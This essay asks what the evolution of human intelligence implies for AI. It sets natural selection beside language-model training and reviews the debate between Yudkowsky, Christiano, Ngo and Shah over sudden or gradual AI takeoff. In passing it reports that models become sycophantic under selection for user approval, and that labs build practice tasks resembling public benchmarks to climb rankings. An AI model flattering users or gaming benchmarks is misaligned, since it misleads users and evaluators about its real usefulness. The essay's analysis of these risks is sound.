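# What the evolution of primate intelligence tells us about artificial intelligence

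## What natural selection rewards and what AI developers reward

Before computers, humans were the only known example of general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains. That intelligence came from natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. Natural selection acted on the ancestors of humans for hundreds of millions of years, and no engineer directed it. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have relied heavily on this history, partly because they have little other evidence. They disagree about whether the limits and motives of an evolved primate mind carry over to machines that people build for other purposes. They also disagree about whether the rapid rise of humans after their line split from that of chimpanzees is a reason to expect AI to advance suddenly rather than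 gradually.

Both disputes depend on how closely the process that shaped human minds resembles the process that shapes AI systems.

### Selection without foresight

*Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009) describes a process with two steps. First, copying errors in DNA (mutations) and the reshuffling of existing variants create differences among individuals. A mutation is no more likely to happen because it would be useful, and most mutations do nothing or do harm. The second step, sorting, is not random. Individuals whose traits suit the environment slightly better leave more offspring on average, so those traits make up a larger share of the next generation. Even a very small advantage adds up over many generations. The sorting can be severe. An oyster may release 114 million eggs in one spawn, yet oyster populations stay roughly level, which means that each pair leaves only about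 two offspring that reproduce.

Natural selection favors traits that increase fitness, which here means expected reproductive success in the present environment, not strength or health. A trait that shortens animals' lives can still become more common if it leads them to have more offspring. Selection doesn't favor a trait that makes life longer or easier without increasing reproduction.

Fitness also depends only on current conditions. Gregory stresses that natural selection cannot make a trait more common now because of benefits it will bring a million years later. However, a trait that has long given no advantage can become useful when conditions change. A selection pressure is anything in the environment that makes a given trait raise or lower fitness at a given time, and these pressures shift. Natural selection also doesn't arrive at the best possible design, because each generation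 starts from the bodies that already exist and improving one feature often makes another worse.

A larger brain becomes more common only where it leads to more offspring overall, despite the energy it uses. The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to figures collected in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026). Klotz also argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to have survival value in the long run. He points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens its own existence. This comparison is uneven because it sets a group of related genera against a single species, and fitness is not a measure of survival over hundreds of millions of years. Still, most lineages have done well without general intelligence,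 and natural selection does not consistently push life towards it.

Klotz dates the first unambiguous evidence of complex multicellular life to about 600 million years ago. The Cambrian explosion, when animal body plans diversified rapidly, came about 540 million years ago. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split between humans and chimpanzees at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The human line has therefore been separate for about 1% of the time since complex life appeared, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 0.05% of it.

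### How developers shape a language model

Most of the current argument is about large language models, which produce text one fragment (a "token") at a time. They are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a training objective, the quantity that training should improve, and an algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts the weights. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats. Mutation differs because each change happens before its effects are tested, and nothing steers it towards an improvement.

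In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, briefly describes the pressures that act on such a model. He estimates that most of the training signal comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text. In an interview with Karpathy, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room to store less than a tenth of a bit per token. The network cannot keep the text in so little space. Karpathy says it keeps a hazy recollection and also develops something more valuable, internal routines for spotting and continuing patterns, which it can apply to new material.

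Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts its behaviour according to a reward for results, such as whether its code passes tests. The order of the two stages matters, as Karpathy learned at OpenAI when he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, before there were strong language models to build on. He told Patel that an agent that starts from nothing mashes keys, almost never stumbles on a reward, and so has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train similar agents successfully because pretraining has already given the agents a usable picture of the world.

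Companies then test their products on users by showing different versions to different groups and keeping the version that does better, which is called an A/B test. Karpathy thinks this kind of selection, scored by the number of daily users, increasingly shapes language models, and he blames it for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its users. He offers no internal data from a laboratory, so this is best taken as an industry expert's judgement. The same applies to his broader claim that "commercial evolution" has replaced biological evolution, with companies building on the models that people use and pay for.

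Predicting text, passing checkable tests and collecting approval are all stand-ins for usefulness, and developers pursue other stand-ins as well. A reader's web note, *Note (2025-12-20 06:31)* (2025), reproduces a passage that appears to come from Karpathy's review of the year. The passage describes laboratory teams building practice tasks that closely resemble the public benchmarks, the standard tests by which people compare models. A model can climb the rankings that way with a much smaller gain in general ability. Developers try to select for usefulness, but the training process rewards whatever they have found a way to measure.

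### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy's essay compares the pressures that shape animals and language models. He considers this difference more important than differences in hardware or learning algorithm, because the pressure determines where each kind of mind ends up in the long run. In his account, an animal has a continuous, embodied self that has to keep itself alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection has given animals strong drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction, and ready-made responses such as fear, anger and disgust. Because they are social, they use much of their brainpower to work out what others think and who is friend or foe. A language model has not gone through natural selection. Pretraining makes it an imitator that can take on the manner of any part of its training text, reinforcement learning gives it a habit of guessing what task lies behind a prompt, and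 selection by users leads it to flatter them. Elsewhere he calls language models ghosts or spirits, to stop people from thinking of them as animals.

He also uses the comparison to explain why models can be very good at one task and very bad at a similar one. He argues that an animal faces many different tasks, some of them against active opponents, and dies if it fails at any of them, whereas a model doesn't die if it miscounts the letters in "strawberry" (a well-known error at the time). This is overstated, because animals often fail at things and live. On Gregory's account of fitness, a failure matters only to the extent that it reduces an animal's number of offspring, so an animal can be very bad at anything its environment doesn't require. Chimpanzees would also look uneven if they were tested on long division. But he is right that animals in the wild face many tasks at once that no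 one chose, whereas developers choose the tasks for their models.

Karpathy told Patel that animal analogies call for caution, and gave the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. The zebra doesn't have to learn this, because evolution built the ability in, through a process nobody knows how to reproduce. Karpathy doesn't plan to try, since he wants to build useful things rather than animals. His practical substitute is pretraining, which he calls "crappy evolution" because it gives a network a lot of built-in content before further training. So even the most prominent critic of the animal analogy gives pretraining a role that evolution plays in animals, though he thinks it builds in different things.

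The argument is weakest on how different those contents are, as Karpathy concedes in a sentence near the end of his essay. He writes that language models are humanity's first contact with a non-animal intelligence, but that the contact is muddled because the models still learn from human artefacts. Evolved animals wrote the training text. It is full of people who fear death, want promotion, bear grudges and bargain for their lives, and a network that learns to predict such writing learns something about how such people behave. A model can therefore write a fearful paragraph without having been selected for fear of death. Showing that a selection pressure is missing rules out only one way a model could acquire a trait, since it could still acquire the trait from the data. Whether an imitated motive ever comes to drive a model's own behaviour is a further question, which only evidence from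 actual systems can settle.

The difference in foresight is also easy to overstate, because gradient descent has none. Each adjustment reduces the error on the examples at hand, much as natural selection favours only traits that help organisms survive and reproduce now. But unlike human evolution, AI training is directed by developers who can plan ahead. They can choose an objective with a future product in mind, keep funding a method that hasn't yet produced useful results, and change the objective when they dislike what comes out.

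### What "slow" and "fast" mean

The terms used in the argument about pace are misleading. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. In a slow or gradual takeoff, weaker systems already have large effects before the most powerful ones arrive. In a fast or sudden takeoff, AI's impact rises far above earlier trends after few large effects beforehand.

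Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test, which has become the usual reference point. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes both. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The same should hold at other scales, with a doubling in eight years before any doubling in two. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling would be part of a four-year doubling and every takeoff would count as slow.

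A "slow" takeoff need not allow decades of adjustment. At growth of 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. Suppose growth in four successive years were 10, 20, 30 and 40%. Output would multiply by 2.4, and if it then doubled in the fifth year, the takeoff would still count as slow, though Bostrom's timescale would class it as moderate.

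A fast takeoff would not be entirely unprecedented. Kokotajlo searched historical estimates of gross world product for any doubling in *n* years that had no earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Something similar most likely happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list, so by this measure it was gradual. Both precedents come from the earliest part of the record, where the data are thin and much depends on how one fills the gaps.

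Output may also be the wrong thing to watch. The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. In an invented example, everything else stays at 100 while the AI part grows tenfold every year, from 0.0125 to 0.125, 1.25, 12.5 and then 125. Total output rises from about 100 to 112.5 over the first three years, then doubles to 225 in the fourth, with no earlier four-year doubling. Christiano's test would classify this as a fast takeoff, even though AI progressed smoothly, at the same growth rate every year.

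The result depends on keeping the two parts separate, because if early AI makes everyone else more productive, total output starts climbing sooner and the four-year doubling has time to happen. The essay treats this as crucial and doubts that early AI would have this effect. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the whole. Whether offices and factories follow this rule is an empirical question. Until that is settled, Christiano's test is better suited to measuring sudden change in the world than in the technology.

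The two camps' views also partly overlap. Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson, yet he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His main opponent in that debate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI.

### Four uses of the same history

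People cite evolution to support quite different claims about AI, and treating these claims as one analogy that either works or fails causes a lot of confusion.

The most modest claim is that general intelligence is possible. Natural selection produced it out of ordinary matter, without understanding anything, so no law of nature forbids it. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show when developers might build general intelligence or that any current method will produce it.

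A bolder inference is that if an unguided process found general intelligence, the amount of work it did may put a ceiling on how much engineers will need. The best-known version is the evolution anchor, which estimates the computation needed for transformative AI as all the computation done by nervous systems over evolution. A looser version infers difficulty from how long each step took. Karpathy did this when Patel asked him whether he was surprised that intelligence had evolved. He said that bacteria were around for some two billion years before anything more complicated evolved, which suggests a very hard step. Animals needed perhaps a couple of hundred million years to get to intelligence, which suggests an easier one, and the cleverness of ravens, whose brains are built quite differently from those of apes, hints that it may have arisen more than once. Even so, his intuition was that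 evolution would get stuck on animals with bigger muscles.

Every estimate of this kind is subject to an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. They would see that intelligence had evolved there whether the odds were one in two or one in a trillion.

Karpathy mostly uses his comparison to argue against expecting any intelligent thing to share the goals evolution gave humans, such as staying alive, gaining status and having children. He has also reasoned from the timing of evolution to the difficulty of producing intelligence. This is consistent because the two arguments rest on different assumptions. The argument about goals works only if animals and machines face similar pressures, or if machines pick up human motives from their training data. The argument about difficulty requires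 neither, but it does require evolution and AI development to be comparably efficient searches, an assumption that has its own problems.

Both sides of the debate over how fast AI will advance cite the same evolutionary history. Those who expect a fast takeoff point out that only six million years separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. Christiano replies, according to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that evolution had not been optimising for the abilities that made the difference, whereas developers will optimise AI for usefulness all along. The two sides disagree about what natural selection rewarded during those six million years, and about whether what AI developers reward will change less.

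## The argument from chimpanzees and humans, and the reply that selection changed its target

Yudkowsky has cited the rise of humans as evidence for a sudden takeoff since late 2008, when he and Hanson debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged later filled a book, and Yudkowsky has restated the argument several times since. Premise by premise, it runs:

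1. For hundreds of millions of years, animals with better brains gained a little, such as a few more instincts or a better memory, and went on living much as other animals did.
2. In the few million years after the split from chimpanzees, the human line gained language and abstract thought, and then mathematics, guns and spacecraft.
3. The brain itself changed only modestly. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it had time to add only a limited number to an ancestor that resembled a chimpanzee.
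4. Selection never rewarded most of what humans can now do. It rewarded chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and the brains that did these things turned out to be good enough for nuclear physics.
5. Somewhere among the possible designs for a mind, then, a small change brings a very wide range of new abilities. AI developers are searching among designs for minds too, and they may come upon a similar place.

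If all this is right, an AI system could differ only slightly from its predecessor and yet do vastly more. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early response to Christiano, describes the same history as the usual evidence for a discontinuous takeoff, because ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees evolved into a species that dominates the world in a geologically short time.

Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees to argue against the intuition that a slightly worse version of a powerful thing must be nearly as powerful. He wrote in 2021 that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. The 95% is rhetorical, since nobody has a unit for brain technology, but the example doesn't depend on the exact figure.

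Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make this kind of reasoning more exact. He proposed that each side write down a curve relating investment in thinking ability to its return, so that historical evidence could count against the curve. *New report*, the post that announced the work, gives an example. The brains of human ancestors kept growing over evolutionary time, even though brains use a lot of energy. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the gain in fitness from each further increase in size had risen, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved.

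This reading already includes a change in the selection pressure on brains. Yudkowsky adds that the cause was inside the brain, where a better design made extra tissue more valuable, and an engineer might find a similar improvement. If the cause was instead external, such as a new diet or larger groups, engineers could learn much less from the growth in brain size. We can't tell which kind of cause it was from brain size alone.

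The chimpanzee comparison also doesn't support one part of Yudkowsky's full case for a fast takeoff. The central question of his 2013 report is whether a mind can reinvest its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. In one example, he imagines minds that run a million times as fast as human ones and get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. Human ancestors never rewired their own brains by design, so their history doesn't test this kind of self-improvement. At most, it shows that changes to the brain brought large gains in ability during one stretch of evolution.

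### Seven million years as one year

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, scaled the comparison to AI's history. He starts counting evolution at the Cambrian, which he puts at 500 million years ago, and AI in 1955, when researchers proposed the 1956 Dartmouth Conference that most histories treat as the field's founding. He allows seven million years between the ancestor shared with chimpanzees and modern humans. That is 1.4% of 500 million years, and the same share of AI's 67 years when he wrote is about 11 months. Counting to 2026 instead gives almost exactly one year.

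So if AI passed through the same stages at the same relative speed, about a year would separate an AI as capable as a chimpanzee from one as capable as a human. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world's output. There would be no time for output to double over four years before it doubled in one, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

Alexander himself calls this a "very very unlikely and forced comparison", because it requires the history of evolution and the history of AI to run at the same speed. Nothing links the two speeds, so the resulting figures are not a sound basis for planning. The answer also depends heavily on the starting point. If AI's history starts in 2012, when deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the same step takes ten weeks. On Alexander's original scale, the 10,000 years since the first farmers correspond to about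 12 hours.

The seven million years also included intermediate stages. In Alexander's summary, *Homo erectus* probably had language but no mathematics, and it reached most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. Such stages make the change look less like a single leap than comparing only chimpanzees with humans suggests.

But the argument does not need the conversion into years. Its main claim is that a small change in design produced a large change in ability, and Christiano set out to challenge this inference.

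### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would still transform the world, so large effects should arrive before the most powerful systems do. Chimpanzees are a difficult case for this argument because they look like slightly worse humans but have had very little effect on the world.

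His explanation, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, is that a chimpanzee's success in leaving offspring is largely independent of the abilities that later gave humans their advantage. There is some overlap, or humans would never have evolved. But selection in chimpanzees doesn't primarily favour making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it shouldn't be surprising if some simple changes that evolution hasn't made would make chimpanzees much better at all three.

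Selection pressures can also shift quickly. Christiano thinks no comparable shift will happen to AI projects as a group, because developers want useful systems throughout, but he allows that something similar often happens within a single training run.

Someone might object that evolution always selected for fitness, and that intelligence has greatly increased human numbers. Christiano answers that natural selection can't favour skills for how much they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. He adds that intelligence benefits groups of humans far more than any one of them, while selection acts on individuals, who barely gain from passing on what they know. If an ape works out a better way to crack nuts and the whole troop copies it, the inventor's rivals feed their young just as well, so the inventor gains little over them.

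Christiano generalises from this that a process that optimises some measure changes it smoothly, while measures it does not optimise can change very fast. He says unoptimised features of human technology do this all the time. For example, a refrigerator maker that competes on price may leave energy use alone for years, then cut it sharply once a law makes waste expensive. If developers optimise AI for usefulness, its usefulness should change smoothly, like the refrigerator's price.

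Alexander describes the chimpanzee's position as an overhang, meaning that a small change could unlock an ability that stays unrealised because nothing selects for it. He compares it to a company that keeps improving its products but has never set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Outsiders would see a sudden leap in the company's abilities, but the leap was possible only because the chief executive was oddly indifferent to profit and had neglected an obvious step for years.

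Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named this the changing selection pressures argument in 2020. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* defines it as the claim that evolution began at some point to optimise for scientific ability or the accumulation of culture, and that AI developers will optimise for something like this from the beginning. Evolution can't literally have optimised for scientific ability in prehistory, because Stone Age people didn't have more children by being good at science. Selection may have begun to favour learning from others, talking or making tools, and science then came from brains shaped for those purposes. This difference between what selection favoured and the scientific ability that resulted matters a good deal to Yudkowsky's answer.

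### A weak precedent and a gradual forecast

Christiano makes two claims in his reply. The first is that human evolution is weak evidence for a jump in AI, because a change in what selection rewarded could have produced the human jump. The second is that the usefulness of AI will rise gradually. This claim needs much more support, since one can accept the first and still not know how AI will develop.

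Christiano gave a bound for the negative claim, which some arithmetic makes clearer. If intelligence doesn't by nature come in jumps, there is still some probability *p* that human evolution would show one because selection changed its target. If intelligence does come in jumps, the probability that human evolution would show one is at most 1. The human case can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence comes in jumps by at most 1/*p*. For illustration, if someone starts out giving that view a 10% chance, the human case can raise it to at most 18% when *p* is one half, and to at most 85% when *p* is 2%.

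So the strength of the reply depends on how plausible the changed target would have seemed beforehand. In his 2021 answer, Yudkowsky objected that theories which explain away a few inconvenient data points often deserve a low prior probability. That is fair in general, but this theory rests on ordinary facts about natural selection, which has no foresight and often fails to favour what would help a group. Those facts would give it a reasonably high *p* even if no one had needed to explain humans.

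To support the positive claim, Christiano has to show that developers can recognise usefulness, that they aim for it throughout, and that progress tends to be smooth wherever people aim for something. The evidence for the last point comes mainly from the record of other technologies. Astral Codex Ten lists chess engines, ships and computers among the smooth cases, and Bitcoin, nuclear bombs and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as counterexamples. Yudkowsky objects that Christiano treats smoothness as the default and then needs only some reason to set each exception aside.

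### A toy model

An invented example shows how the same rate of improvement can look sudden or gradual. A process makes 100 improvements to an ape-like lineage in every period, each worth one point. For the first nine periods, 99 of every 100 improvements go to climbing, fighting and finding fruit, and one goes to usefulness, meaning whatever an employer would pay for. In the tenth period conditions change, and 90 of the 100 go to usefulness. The lineage's usefulness reaches 9 points after nine periods, then jumps to 99 in the tenth.

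Suppose a developer makes improvements at the same rate but puts 90 of every 100 into usefulness from the start. Usefulness reaches 810 after nine periods and 900 after ten. In the tenth period, when the lineage becomes eleven times as useful, the developer's system becomes 11% more useful.

| Period | All improvements in the lineage | Usefulness of the lineage | Usefulness of the developer's system | The same system if abilities combine at 500 |
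|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 500 | 5 | 450 | 450 |
| 6 | 600 | 6 | 540 | 5,400 |
| 9 | 900 | 9 | 810 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99 | 900 | 9,000 |

The column that selection had been neglecting jumps, but the lineage's total improvements never do. The developer also has something worth selling after the first period, and Christiano expects AI to differ from evolution in this way. He thinks the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee, built by people who want reasoning, would already have a decent fraction of a human's economic value.

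The model's result is smooth because of assumptions that may not hold, such as that improvements simply add up. The last column instead assumes that once a system has 500 useful improvements, they begin to work together and each counts ten times as much. Usefulness then rises from 450 to 5,400 in one step, even though the developer aims at it in every period.

It also assumes that the developer overlooks nothing. Suppose one change would triple the value of everything else, but no one tries it until the tenth period. Usefulness then rises from 810 to 2,700. Or suppose the developer can't reward usefulness directly and rewards a test score instead. If only one in 90 of the improvements that raise the score makes the system more useful, the developer is in the same position as the lineage, and replacing the test in the tenth period gives the same leap from 9 to 99.

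Feedback produces a different pattern. Suppose each point of usefulness adds one improvement to the next period's 100, as if the system helped with its own research. Usefulness then goes to 90, 261 and 586, and roughly doubles each period after that. The growth is steep but has no break. Whether it would feel sudden depends on whether a period lasts years or weeks.

### Yudkowsky's answer: generality

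In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in a written chat, and the two then argued directly. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as replying that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. To build the first nuclear plant, a species has to master physics, chemistry, metallurgy and the behaviour of heat, none of which its ancestors had to deal with. Natural selection was never going to adapt an animal to each of these separately. Humans built the plant with brains selected for making hand axes and competing socially, plus some later inventions in how to think, which could spread very fast because they needed no new biology.

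A change in selection's target can explain why human ancestors became better at whatever selection had started to reward, but it can't by itself explain why brains that had become better at making tools and outwitting rivals could also do physics. Explaining that requires the further claim that some abilities carry over widely to problems outside the conditions that produced them. If this is true of minds in general, it is true of machines too, whatever evolution selected for.

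Christiano can accept that such wide-ranging abilities exist. He argued in 2018 that if they are so useful, developers will try to get them as early as possible, even if the resulting system is slow or expensive. The first general AI systems would then be well below human level and would improve from there. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that this was very plausibly true, but denied that it led to a slow takeoff. He argued that someone might quickly give such a system 100 times as much computation, and that it might already write code, do exact arithmetic and work through data at speeds no early human could approach.

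Yudkowsky also conceded that because humans evolved general intelligence without anything aiming for it, the curve should look at least somewhat different when people do aim for it. He cited two attempts of the time, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, and considered both more general than an animal at a comparable stage, but in an oddly shallow way. By 2021, then, he agreed that the human curve wasn't a template for AI. He still held that it proves something about what is possible, and that a gradual takeoff requires developers to find many partly general systems of great economic value before they find a fully general one.

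Alexander thinks Yudkowsky "sort of kind of grants" the point about optimisation, then returns to his 2013 position that one should stop using analogies and reason directly about how AI will work. Alexander says Yudkowsky should then stop bringing up chimpanzees, which he still does quite a lot. Alexander concluded that the comparison deserves little weight as evidence.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about self-improvement in much the same way. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a tiny change in design can separate a process that dies out from one that explodes, as in a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on whether each neutron leads on average to 0.999 or 1.001 further neutrons. Alexander couldn't see what in AI would correspond to dying out, since improvements don't decay as neutrons do. He also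 thought a system might be able to do two-thirds of AI research without being able to do all of it. He supposed that interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems.

In their direct conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether more investment would make jumps in AI progress rarer, which bears on the positive claim. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano answered that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field that small teams had occupied. He thought they should become rarer as hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars flow into AI, because investors will already have taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky thought the money could easily fund the wrong work, and pointed out that all the world's spending on transport before 1903 didn't produce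 a gradual series of slightly worse versions of the Wright Flyer. Christiano's view requires investors to know roughly which methods will work, or at least to try enough of them that they don't miss any large gains.

Neither man could find a good test of their disagreement. Yudkowsky expects steady growth until a sudden catastrophe, and Christiano expects steady growth that accelerates. Alexander remarks that these two worlds look the same until the catastrophe comes. The two men eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but their odds differed only slightly and Alexander couldn't work out how the bet related to the rest of the dispute. He also reported that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four percentage points lower than before the debate,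 and that the median answer in a small survey moved from the middle of a nine-point scale to 7, on Yudkowsky's side. These figures measure how persuasive the two men were and aren't evidence about what happened to chimpanzees.

### Ngo's two questions

In a critique written a year before that exchange, Ngo set aside Yudkowsky's argument and argued that Christiano's depends on two questions. The first is whether simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He put the probability of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, but admitted that both questions were hard to pin down.

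On the first, he considers three possible reasons why no other animal has anything close to human culture. He gives a 40% chance that culture is of little use to an animal until its general and social intelligence are nearly human, for instance because skills die out when animals copy them inaccurately. He gives a 45% chance that culture was useful but hard for selection to favour, since a speaker needs a listener and listeners need some protection against lies. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture is too complicated to evolve without a lot of other intelligence.

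Only the explanation based on weak selection fits Christiano's account. Under the other two, to which Ngo gives a combined 55%, abilities become useful abruptly once others are in place, and an AI developer could run into the same thing. Ngo also sees a problem for the weak-selection explanation, which he rates highest. Altruism faces similar obstacles, yet many animals behave altruistically, probably because altruism began among relatives and spread from there. If early culture was even more useful, it's odd that it didn't spread the same way. He still gives weak selection 45% because he finds it quite plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

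Ngo also looks for other cases of sudden evolutionary change. Multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion might qualify. Smaller examples are invasive species and runaway sexual selection, in which a mating preference drives a trait to extremes. But he thinks the objective changed in these two smaller cases, and the species didn't suddenly become much fitter in a fixed environment. This partly supports Christiano, because it means a changed target is a familiar cause of rapid biological change.

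Ngo is more doubtful about developers. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which criticized the approach, and other sciences have missed ideas of similar importance. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could make chimpanzees vastly fitter. Christiano could answer that sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology even though people often overlook big ideas. Ngo replies that AI is unlike most technologies, because an algorithm does most of the detailed design and humans contribute only at a high level.

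Computation has been growing quickly. If insight and computation are substitutes, this growth reduces the relative improvement from a new idea. An idea worth a fixed 100 points doubles the performance of a system at 100 but adds only 1% to a system at 10,000. If they are complements, growth in computation increases the improvement, so the longer everyone overlooks an idea, the larger the jump when someone finds it. In another invented example, performance is the fourth root of the computation used, and a new idea changes this to the square root. With 16 units of computation, the idea raises performance from 2 to 4. With 65,536 units, it raises performance from 16 to 256. Ngo tentatively guessed that insight and computation used to be substitutes in AI, when programs contained a lot of hand-coded knowledge, and had been moving towards being complements.

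Another is that developers don't understand in detail what training does to a network, so they may be poorly placed to notice what it lacks. Even when they know which abilities they want, they may be unable to specify them, a problem Ngo calls capabilities misspecification. If good feedback is hard to supply, or the right training environment is hard to build, developers optimise for whatever they can easily measure and hope that the skills carry over. He thinks developers made GPT-3 this way. This puts developers in something like evolution's position, because their optimiser improves one thing while the ability they care about arises as a side effect.

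On the other side, Ngo also mentions that an animal has to be competent at everything its life requires, whereas people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities. A system that does half a job well is already worth paying for. The usefulness of AI could therefore rise fairly smoothly even if its underlying abilities improve in jumps.

One commenter calculated from Ngo's numbers that if a no to either question defeats Christiano, and the answers are independent, Christiano has a 15% chance of being right (50% of 30%) and Yudkowsky has an 85% chance. Yet Ngo had said that he moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. The answers aren't independent, as he acknowledged elsewhere in the discussion, and without independence Yudkowsky's chance could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Ngo explained that he moved so little because the dispute had reached its fourth level: an argument that AI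 will improve itself rapidly, support for it from the human case, Christiano's rebuttal, and an objection to the rebuttal. At each level people become less sure that they are arguing about the right thing, so a successful objection at the fourth level should change their view of the original argument only a little.

### Shah's defence of the reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had asked the wrong questions. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he wrote that of course some simple changes would make chimpanzees better at culture, since otherwise humans could hardly have evolved. He thought that what developers select for matters far more than how clever they are. He would expect gradual progress even if humans were as bad at optimising as evolution, as long as they judged AI systems by their usefulness. He found it strange to expect more jumps from less capable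 researchers, because fundamental breakthroughs, such as nuclear weapons, depend on deep understanding.

Ngo then returned to his first question, whether the human jump came from the odd route that evolution took or from the way a mind's usefulness depends on its design. He proposed a thought experiment in which breeders select, generation after generation, the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, and asked whether the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than humans did. Shah said yes, provided that the breeders also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards no. Nobody can run this test, but it is a good one because the breeders, like AI developers, have a goal in mind and can reward partial progress.

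Shah also objected to calling the absence of culture in other animals an oversight. He imagined himself as a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late, because a problem in relativity requires it, and learns it quickly thanks to his practice with physics. A graph of his ability in algebra would show a sharp jump, but no one would conclude that he had been trying to learn algebra for years and doing it badly. Similarly, he argued, evolution was selecting for reproductive success, not culture. Ngo replied that culture eventually proved very good for fitness, so one can equally well say that evolution optimised for fitness badly. Christiano's original essay contains both descriptions.

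Shah's late start explains why his algebra had been poor, but he doesn't discuss why he then progressed so quickly. Physics had already given him most of what he needed. Yudkowsky would similarly say that the human brain already had most of what it needed for nuclear engineering. If useful abilities build on one another like this, developers could also see some of them arrive very quickly, even while the broader measure they care about keeps rising at its usual rate.

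Shah said that to defeat the argument, Ngo would have to show that humans won't select AI systems for intelligence or early culture, because that would be the true counterpart of what happened in evolution. Capabilities misspecification partly supports this claim, but probably not enough to defeat the argument. A flawed test of usefulness still partly measures usefulness, and a developer who finds that a high-scoring system doesn't help customers has a strong reason to change the test. Nothing similar corrected natural selection when apes failed to develop science. For misspecification to produce a jump as large as the human one, developers' measures would have to miss something important for a long time, while the systems still sold well enough that no one looked for it.

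Near the end of the exchange, Shah asked Ngo a more concrete question. Would a monkey with a mutation that gave it a little early culture have more children? If so, selection would have favoured culture in many species, and the fact that only one developed it to such a degree points to an obstacle in how minds work, which machines might share. If not, perhaps because the monkey has no one to learn from or because its rivals benefit just as much, then selection did not favour culture, for the reasons Christiano gave.

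## Culture, lifetime learning and training

If a monkey works out something useful and no other monkey copies it, the discovery is lost when the monkey dies. Studies of animal culture have found exceptions, but most of what animals have learned was probably lost this way. This loss is central to a second dispute about the human case. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about what natural selection and AI developers reward, while other writers have asked whether training an AI system corresponds to natural selection at all.

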